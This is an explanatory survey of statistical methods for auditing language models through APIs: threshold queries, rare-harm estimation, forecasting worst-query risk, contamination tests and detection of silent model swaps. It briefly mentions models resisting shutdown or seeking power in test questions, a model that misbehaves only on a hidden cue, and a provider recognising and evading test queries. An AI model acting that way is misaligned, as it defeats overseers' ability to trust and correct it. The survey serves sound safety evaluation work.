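$$\hat\ell_\alpha = \ln 2 + \frac{\alpha\,\bigl(q_\alpha(U) - Y\bigr)}{g(U)\,U(1-U)}\,\bigl(B - \mathbf{1}\{U \le \tfrac12\}\bigr)$$

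Here $g$ is the density from which the evaluator draws thresholds. The last bracket is zero whenever the model's answer matches the one that a score of 0.5 would give, so only queries where the two answers differ affect the choice of temperature.

On average, this recovered over 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling across 100 random splits, each with 1,024 original questions for fitting. Extraction needed about five to six queries per question for a similar result. Fitting a single number is much easier than estimating the error in every bin, which may explain why so little of the improvement is lost with one-bit access.

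Plaud and colleagues suggest calling the API with the fitted temperature. With text-only access, this makes the frequencies over repeated runs better calibrated but doesn't reveal a calibrated probability for a particular question. To decide whether to defer, an operator could instead convert the desired threshold back to the original scale and make one more threshold query. If the fitted temperature is 2, a calibrated 0.9 corresponds to an original score of 0.988, so a query with a bias of −4.394 on "true" would show whether the answer is reliable enough to use.

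All of these results are limited to binary answers, and extending the method to several classes is an unsolved problem. The results also rely on an emulation of the restricted API, in which Plaud and colleagues computed most of the one-bit answers from known scores. They checked the mechanism itself on 4,000 queries to the four open models, adding a bias of 50 to both answer tokens to ensure that the model chose one of them. All the answers agreed with the hidden scores. A commercial API might still behave differently, for example if its output at temperature 0 varies between runs.

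Forcing an answer this way could also be a problem in safety tests, because a model that would have refused has to pick A or B. The method doesn't work if a provider doesn't offer logit bias, or if a model reasons at length before giving its verdict.

### Could threshold queries trace a precision-recall curve?

An evaluator who can't see a classifier's scores still appears to be able to measure its precision-recall curve, and more directly than its calibration. This is an inference from Plaud and colleagues' method, as they don't discuss precision-recall curves. If a classifier answers "safe" or "unsafe", a query at threshold $t$ returns the label an operator would get by applying $t$ to the visible score. Running the labelled test set at one threshold gives the exact precision and recall on that set, and ten thresholds give ten points on the curve. The evaluator doesn't need midpoints, because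 a precision-recall curve depends only on which items are above each threshold.

Assigning each threshold to a different group of prompts would require only one query per prompt, but it wastes labels when harm is rare. ToxicChat's test set has 362 toxic prompts, so each of ten groups would have about 36, and the standard error of each recall estimate could reach 8 percentage points. Querying all 5,083 prompts at ten thresholds takes about 51,000 one-token calls. Generating a hundred replies to each prompt, as Hu and colleagues did to count refusals, would take ten times as many calls.

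Threshold queries also separate items at the top of the ranking, where sampling produces ties. A query at a threshold of 99.99% gives different answers for prompts at 99.9% and 99.999%, and it requires a bias of −9.2, well within OpenAI's documented range. Average precision needs more queries because it depends on the complete order, but a binary search for each item would recover that order as finely as needed.

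Logit bias would also have allowed the adjustment missing from Meta's comparison of Llama Guard with GPT-4. If GPT-4 gave its verdict as one of two single tokens, an evaluator who saw only labels could have made it gradually stricter until the two models' recall matched. An operator could keep the chosen bias in the live filter, which would give a text-only classifier an adjustable threshold.

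## Estimating how often a model produces a rare harmful output

Threshold queries work when a model chooses between two tokens, but harmful replies are free text. A well-trained model may write one only once in many thousands of runs, so an evaluator who counts them will often find none, which is weak evidence that the rate is very low. If a model produces harmful outputs at rate $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate after $n$ clean runs is therefore about $3/n$, or 0.3% after a thousand runs.

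To show that a model produces a harmful output at most once per million runs, an evaluator needs about three million runs with no harmful outputs. A model with a true rate of 0.23 per million would still fail that test half the time by producing at least one. Measuring a rate of one per million to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million runs, because the evaluator has to see about a hundred harmful outputs.

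Even a rate of one in a million produces one harmful output a day, on average, in a model that answers a million queries a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single run misses. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models and had another model judge the replies. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

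| Model | One reply at temperature 0 | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B until about 1,000 replies were sampled per request, and to more requests than Qwen2.5 7B after that.

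Errors by the judge could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself produce a hit for 63% of the requests. The 17.9% for Olmo suggests that this judge erred less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies. But measuring a rate of one in a million by counting requires a judge that wrongly flags fewer than one harmless reply in a million, and few judges are that accurate.

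### Scoring a text instead of waiting for it

An evaluator who can look up the probability of each token in a supplied text can calculate how likely the model is to write that text. Suppose a harmful sentence has twenty tokens and the model assigns each one a probability of 0.5, given the tokens before it. The sentence's probability is then $0.5^{20}$, or about 9.5 in ten million. The evaluator can get this figure with one query, but would need millions of runs to see the sentence even a few times by sampling.

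This shortcut has two conditions. The first is that the interface must score text that the evaluator supplies, which is the third level of access. Logprobs of generated tokens are not enough, because the model will almost never generate the sentence. An evaluator could get around this requirement on an API that returns a few alternatives per token and also allows prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. The evaluator would send twenty requests, each prefilled with one more token of the sentence than the last, and read the next token's logprob from each response. This works only if the next token is always among the returned alternatives.

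The probability of one harmful sentence is only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, since many other sentences would be equally harmful. If there were a thousand equally likely ways to phrase the same instructions, their total probability would be a thousand times that of any one phrasing. An evaluator can add up the probabilities of several texts, provided that none of them is the beginning of another, but can't list every harmful text. Scoring can therefore show that a risk exists but not that it is small, whereas a run of samples with no harmful output gives only an upper bound on the risk.

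The score also applies to sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution. If a product uses top-p sampling and one of the sentence's twenty tokens falls outside the cut-off, the product can't generate that sentence.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Most of the danger in a large deployment may come from a few unusual queries that a small test doesn't include. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict how bad the worst of these queries would be. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. Even a query that has produced only refusals has an elicitation probability, which may be 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

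They forecast three quantities for a deployment of $n$ queries. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among them. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 0.5. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

Aggregate risk, the probability that at least one query produces a harmful output, can be high even when the riskiest query is unlikely to produce one. If 50,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the aggregate risk is 99.3%.

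To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions. The researchers assume that the scores lead to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, when $\psi$ is large. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in $n$ exceeds is then

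$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

(The paper prints this step with the sign of $b$ reversed.) Since $a$ is negative, the score rises steadily with each tenfold increase in $n$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-8}$ and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-6}$. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the straight line implies that it falls by the same proportion each time the top fraction becomes ten times smaller.

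| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-8}$ (measured) |
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ (measured) |
| 10,000 | $10^{-4.5}$, or 3 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-3.4}$, or 4 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-2.5}$, or 3 in 1,000 |

A test that found nothing worse than one in a million would thus predict a query that succeeds about once in 340 tries.

Nearly all the elicitation probabilities in the study came from logprobs. For misuse, the researchers had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer per question, or of only its key word given the words before it. The second measure gives higher values but assumes an attacker can prefill the reply. For misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing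 instructions that set the model's role) and measured the probability of the misaligned answer to two-option questions.

They also ran a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, drawing 100 or 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained the key word anywhere. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The log-normal method is a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

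| Forecast | Probabilities from | Gumbel error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query, fixed harmful answer | Logprobs | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | Logprobs | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed harmful answer | Logprobs | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Worst query, misaligned answer | Logprobs | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned answer | Logprobs | 1.05 | 4.10 |
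| Worst query, key word anywhere in the reply | Repeated sampling | 0.17 | Not possible |
| Behaviour frequency, key word anywhere | Repeated sampling | 0.76 | Not possible |

An average error of 1.67 powers of ten is a factor of nearly 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. The method is therefore usually good but occasionally very wrong, and a developer with a single forecast can't tell which it is. The Gumbel method's errors lean toward overestimation, which is safer: it underestimated the worst query for misuse 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

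With 100 replies per query, the smallest estimate above zero is 0.01, so a forecast has little room to be wrong by several powers of ten. The low error for repeated sampling therefore doesn't show that counting works better than logprobs. Forecasting still helped, with an error of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst one in the test. An outsider with text-only access could repeat this by sampling about a million replies for 10,000 queries. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing that number by abandoning queries early when they are clearly not among the top ten.

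Counting stops working when the behaviour is rarer. The fit needs ten queries with estimates above zero. In the worked example, the ten highest probabilities range from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$, so with 500 replies to each query, all ten estimates would almost certainly be zero and no line could be fitted. The log-normal method had already failed in the sampling experiment because it needs a score for every query and too many estimates were zero. Anthropic could read such small probabilities from Claude 3 Haiku, one of the models in the study, but its customers could not. The two-option questions are an exception, because on an API with logit bias, the threshold queries described above could recover their probabilities from text alone.

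Even with logprobs, the forecasts for misuse mostly estimate the probability of one fixed answer, which is a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour a developer cares about. The experiments also covered at most 90,000 queries for the worst query and 500,000 for aggregate risk, and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when they fail, and a forecast from one style of query may be of little use for another. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to break the target's defences, and the probability of a harmful reply often shifted by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 0.19 under the most harmful rewording.

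When harmful replies are only moderately rare, extrapolation doesn't require logprobs. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied attackers who repeat an attempt until it succeeds. They assume that success probabilities vary between queries according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In one simple case, with an average success rate of 0.5%, the share of queries that succeed at least once in $N$ tries is $N/(N+199)$, which is 33% after 100 tries and 83% after 1,000. Ignoring the differences between queries would overstate the risk here, because if every query had the same 0.5% chance, the shares would be 39% and 99%.

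From 100 samples, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66, presumably in percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The prediction extends to ten times the number of samples, far short of what bounding a rate at one in a million would require.

### Making the harmful output more common

Another way to study a rare output is to sample from a source that produces it often and then correct for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of text $x$ under the model being tested, $q(x)$ its probability under the altered source, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

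$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q$$

Suppose a source gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each of those replies is 100,000 times as likely to come from the source as from the tested model. A thousand samples would contain about 100 harmful replies, each with a weight of 0.00001, so the estimated rate would be one in a million. In practice, the weights are rarely this uniform. If the source almost never produces some kind of harmful reply that the tested model does produce, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high.

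Angell and colleagues built the altered source by steering the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations, to make refusals less likely. They then made the altered source more like the original model, for instance by letting the original finish replies that the steered model had begun. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

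Their evidence is weaker for the rarest outputs. They calculated the reference values from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so a harmful reply with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear only once on average. They also left out requests whose reference value was zero. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the experiment could not confirm a number that small.

Angell and colleagues list steering's need for access to the model's parameters as a limitation. The formula needs only the probability of each sampled text under the tested model, which the third level of access provides, and another source of harmful text with known probabilities. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to build an unsafe version of a model, so an evaluator could sample from the same API under a prompt that encourages harmful replies and then score those replies under the original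 prompt. They didn't test this, and the importance weights might be too uneven for a useful estimate. An evaluator with text-only access couldn't compute these weights.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model to produce the rare event. The training balances making the event common against keeping the importance weights stable. Unlike steering, it doesn't require examples of the event to start with, which are hard to find when the event is very rare. For probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including training.

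That figure comes from events that depend on which tokens appear in the output. The researchers chose test events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, so their results are more trustworthy at this level of rarity than those of Angell and colleagues, but less directly about harm. Their models were also small, at about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, 128 samples after training gave estimates of events rarer than $10^{-7}$ that were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs.

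### Rare inputs and the need for white-box access

Rare outputs can also come from rare inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied models that always choose the most likely token, so a given input always leads to the same output. It examined how often a random input, such as a string of Python code tokens, makes the model output a particular target token. The models were tiny by current standards, with one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run them on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. They chose targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

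They compared four methods, which need different kinds of access:

- Two importance-sampling methods use gradients, which indicate how replacing an input token would change the target's logit, to find inputs that produce the target.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition takes the activations just before the logits and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so $n$ real activations yield $n^2$ artificial ones, and counts how many of those would produce the target.
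- Gaussian Logit Difference needs only logits. It fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and reads off how often the gap would close.

The gradient methods did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The method that used only logits was barely better than guessing the same constant for every target. In this experiment, even the full logit vector helped little without white-box access. That may be partly because the logit method was a deliberately simple baseline. A search that tried random replacements instead of following gradients would also need only logits, but Wu and Hilton didn't test one.

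In "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models", importance sampling performed best, but Wu and Hilton are more interested in methods like Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, which is sometimes practically impossible. For example, a model might compute a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from output to input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that behaved well in training and badly only on some hidden cue might pose a similar problem.

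Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in how Wu and Hilton scored these methods. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate, the loss was

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero because they had found no triggering input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities. Someone evaluating a real model wouldn't have those probabilities, since the method is meant to estimate them.

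Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also introduce an activation-based method that replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. Nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of $10^{-9}$, and each step's probability is easy to estimate. This method usually beat the older Quadratic Logit Decomposition when the loss treated both kinds of error about equally. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that may be acceptable in an audit of catastrophic risks.

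### Error bars on a benchmark average

Most benchmarks report an average over many questions, and the behaviour they measure is usually not rare. Token probabilities make this average more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates two sources of noise in it. One is the choice of questions, since another set might have been harder or easier. The other is that a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

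Let $x$ be a question's success rate over many runs, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single answer to that question. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the benchmark average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

More runs reduce only the second term. If the model answers in one token and the API returns that token's probability, the evaluator can use the probability as the score, which eliminates the second term.

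In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12. A question with success rate $x$ has a variance of $x(1-x)$ between runs, which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 across questions. With one run per question, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Using probabilities removes the 1/6, which cuts the variance by two thirds. The last column shows the standard error for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

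| Score for each question | Variance × $n$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 1/4 | 1.58 points |
| 2 runs | 1/6 | 1.29 points |
| 4 runs | 1/8 | 1.12 points |
| 10 runs | 1/10 | 1.00 points |
| Token probability | 1/12 | 0.91 points |

An evaluator with text-only access can come close to the last row by running each question ten times, so the measurement is still possible without probabilities but takes more model calls. Without the extra runs, matching the last row would take three times as many questions, which are usually harder to obtain than model calls.

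The two-thirds saving assumes that success rates are spread evenly. If the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, there is no noise within questions for probabilities to remove. Rare unwanted behaviour tends towards the other extreme, where most of the variance is within questions. For example, if a model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time on one question in a hundred and never on the rest, about 90% of the variance is within questions, and using probabilities would reduce the total variance roughly tenfold.

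Miller warns against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise. In his example with two possible answers, a temperature of 0 turns every success rate above 0.5 into 1 and every one below 0.5 into 0, which raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also shift the average. If success rates range evenly from 1/3 to 1, the true average is 2/3, but at temperature 0 it becomes 3/4. He recommends using probabilities when the answer is a single token. When the model reasons first, he recommends repeated runs, because the final token's probability is no longer the success rate.

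Probabilities help more when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. Both models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the noise from the choice of questions cancels out, but the noise from individual runs remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the same two kinds of noise and notes that paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller. Suppose both models have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. By Miller's formula, the variance of the difference, multiplied by $n$, is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/12 = 5/12 with one run each and 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12 with probabilities, which is 80% lower. (Miller gives 1/9 for the second case, but his formula gives 1/12.) To get the same precision from single runs, the evaluator would need five times as many questions.

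## Checking for leaked test questions and for silent model changes

An evaluator can measure a score precisely and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the test questions were in the model's training data, a good score may reflect memorization. For example, a model trained to refuse a published list of harmful prompts may still answer new ones. If the API no longer serves the model the evaluator tested, the score is for a model that customers aren't using.

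### Surprising words in unseen text

Developers can search their own training data for test questions, usually by looking for long runs of matching words. Outsiders rarely have that data, so they have to infer from the model's outputs whether a question was in it, which is called membership inference. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, so most methods need the probability of each token in the test question, which is the third level of access.

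Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a simple method called Min-K% Prob. They assumed that a new text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score is the average logprob of the least likely k% of tokens:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

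Here $M$ is the set of those tokens, and a higher score suggests that the text was in the training data. The researchers set k to 20.

Suppose one ten-token text has eight tokens with a logprob of −1, one at −7 and one at −9, and another has ten tokens at −2.4. Both texts average −2.4, so the plain average can't distinguish them. Min-K%, which here averages only the two least likely tokens in each text, gives −8 for the first and −2.4 for the second. This suggests that only the second was in the model's training data.

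Shi and colleagues tested the method on WikiMIA, a set of 394 old Wikipedia articles and 394 articles about events that happened after the models were trained. The method's AUROC averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a plain average over all tokens. Detection was easier with longer texts and larger models. In 2023, they could also run the method on text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model. It separated books the model was known to have memorised from newly published ones with an AUROC of 0.88.

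In a test on leaked benchmarks, researchers planted 200 questions from each of four data sets in 27 million tokens of text and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on it. The detection method's average AUROC was 0.86, but a plain average of the token log probabilities already gave 0.84. The result also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With a rate ten times lower, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The planted questions made up 0.1% of the training text, a far larger share than one benchmark would have among trillions of tokens.

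### Weak results on other data

Later results for Min-K% were worse. *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* reports an average AUROC of 0.629 on WikiMIA, with a different set of models, and 0.593 on a newer collection of Stack Exchange posts. For Llama 2 13B on WikiMIA, the AUROC was 0.535, close to chance. The paper attributes this to large models also giving high probabilities to many texts that were not in their training data. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that training texts are hard to separate from other texts by likelihood.

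Even the better results on WikiMIA are open to doubt, because the seen articles are all old and the unseen ones all new. A method could do well by reacting to unfamiliar names and events, without detecting whether the model had trained on a particular article. A leaked benchmark question and a clean one from the same benchmark don't differ in age like this.

*Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* proposes a score that compares a text with copies in which some words have swapped places. Its average AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.657 on WikiMIA and 0.621 on the forum posts. The paper also gives a method for running such tests on APIs that return only the five most likely tokens. If a token the test needs isn't on the list, the evaluator adds a logit bias to it and raises the bias until the token appears. The bias needed equals the difference in logprob between that token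 and one whose logprob is known. If the known logprob is −6 and the required bias is 9, the missing logprob is −15. A binary search finds the bias in a few queries, but the evaluator has to repeat it for each missing token.

This method flagged 64% of 50 GSM8K questions as part of GPT-4's training data. That is weak evidence of a leak, because the method classified 65% of texts correctly on WikiMIA. If it were equally accurate on seen and unseen texts, it would flag 35% of the questions in a benchmark the model had never seen. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the result against the real training data.

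More recent methods need at least as much access as Min-K%. Min-K%++ compares each token's logprob with the mean and standard deviation over the whole vocabulary (*From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, 2026), so it needs the full logprob vector at every position. The method in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* uses gradients, which require white-box access. *Gap-K%* (2026) assumes access to logits and token probabilities.

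### Testing the order of the questions

A score for a single question has no baseline, because nobody knows what it would have been without the leak. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing a whole benchmark at once. Public benchmarks usually come as a file with the questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should not systematically give it a higher probability than other orders, but a model that memorised part of the file may.

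In the basic version, the evaluator computes the log-probability of the whole file in its original order and in $m$ random orders. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file, is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled files more probable than the original}}{m+1}$$

With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/101, however strong the evidence. The researchers therefore prefer to split the file into $r$ consecutive blocks and shuffle the questions within each one. The statistic for block $i$ is the advantage of the original order:

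$$s_i = \log p(\text{original order}) - \text{mean of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

A t-test then checks whether the average advantage is above zero. If 50 blocks have a mean advantage of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, the t-statistic is $2/(5/\sqrt{50}) = 2.83$ and the p-value is about 0.003.

To validate the test, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten benchmark files, most with about 1,000 questions.

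| Copies in the training data | Benchmarks | P-values, block test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.156, 0.478, 0.462 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | All below $10^{-10}$ |
| 50 or 100 | PIQA and three MMLU subjects | Too small for the software to represent |

In a further experiment, the test became reliable at around four copies. It misses a single copy, but Oren and colleagues cite evidence that one copy barely improves a model's score.

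The researchers also tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of leaks. The strongest evidence was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the science test ARC-Easy. If no questions had leaked, the chance of at least one p-value that low in 31 tests would be about 3%, and the researchers treat the result as borderline.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on the original question order being arbitrary, but many files have numbered or sorted questions. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them. They ask benchmark authors to shuffle their questions before publication and announce that they did, which would take almost no effort for a safety benchmark.

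The test also detects only verbatim copies of the file. It would miss paraphrased questions, and it would probably miss harmful prompts that reached the training data one at a time through papers and blog posts.

### Comparing replies from two versions

A change in the model after the evaluation can also undermine a result. A provider may update the model, run it at lower precision to save money, or edit its system prompt. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

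*Model Equality Testing* (2024) detects such changes from text alone. The evaluator collects replies to the same prompts from two sources, $P$ and $Q$, which may be two providers or one API at two different times. The test measures the distance between them with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

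Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from $P$, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from $Q$, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the sources are identical, replies from different sources agree as often as replies from the same source, and the distance is zero. For example, if $P$ answers "safe" 90% of the time, $Q$ does so 70% of the time, and both otherwise answer "unsafe", two one-word replies agree with probability 0.82 within $P$, 0.58 within $Q$ and 0.66 between them. The squared distance is then 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. To judge whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates the distance.

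Zhu and colleagues proposed a rank-based uniformity test in 2025, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises. For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the API and typically 100 from a reference model run locally, then finds where the API's reply ranks among the reference replies. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly, with about a tenth of them in the lowest tenth. The test needs few API calls, but it can't be used on closed models because the auditor must have a copy of the model.

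*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an AI agent's tool choices. It counts two observations as equal only if the agent chose the same option for the same prompt template. With enough samples, the test can detect any difference in how often the agent picks each tool.

### Tracking the logprobs of one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a much cheaper test for APIs that return logprobs. The evaluator sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records the logprobs of the top candidates. These fluctuate between identical requests, partly because providers process many customers' requests together, so the evaluator repeats the query and averages each token's logprob. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods:

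$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If three tokens have averages of −0.40, −1.50 and −2.90 in the first period and −0.42, −1.46 and −2.96 in the second, $S$ is 0.04. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows whether ordinary fluctuation could produce a difference that large.

The researchers compared this with model equality testing and with checking accuracy on 100 MMLU algebra questions. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to the weights or deleting some of them. The last column gives the smallest share of weights whose deletion each method detected with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

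| Method | Input and output tokens per test | Cost per year | Overall AUROC | Smallest deletion detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 28 and 20 | $0.14 | 0.915 | 0.1% or less |
| MMLU questions | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 | 0.878 | 6% |
| Model equality testing | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 | 0.670 | 50% |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt every hour. Each test compares ten requests per prompt with ten others, so it uses 20 hours of data. Running a full test every hour would cost about 20 times as much, which is still less than $3 a year for logprob tracking.

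Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one ordinary step. A small LoRA update could therefore go unnoticed even with logprobs.

The researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had set a high threshold for raising an alarm, so they probably missed small changes. No provider confirmed a change. Of those the researchers asked, two declined to share details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and one of the 37 alarms probably reflected only a superficial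 change in how the provider converted tokens to text. For a safety evaluator, the method is most useful as a cheap way to tell when to repeat the full tests.

### When the provider wants to hide the change

A provider that secretly serves a cheaper model has a reason to evade these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied this case, focusing on quantised models, which store their weights at lower precision. Such a swap can matter for safety, since lower precision made MULI much worse at detecting harmful requests.

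Text classifiers trained to tell original models from quantised ones were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks hardly helped either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. Model equality testing had a detection rate below 20% for smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantised version, its detection rate was no better than chance.

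Cai and colleagues consider logprobs the strongest evidence available through software, but not sufficient. The same model gives slightly different logprobs on different hardware, and comparing them with the advertised model's requires a copy of that model. A provider could also recognise test queries and send only those to the genuine model. The researchers see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model is running. In their test, using this hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when the server was busy.

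Without a copy of a closed model, an evaluator can still check whether it has changed by comparing its current logprobs with those recorded on the day of the safety test.

### How far sampling can replace the missing probabilities

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) tests whether a particular model wrote a text, using the average logprob of the text's tokens. When an API returns no logprobs, the method estimates each token's probability by giving the model the preceding tokens and repeatedly sampling the next one. With 1,000 samples, detection was nearly as good as with exact probabilities in most settings.

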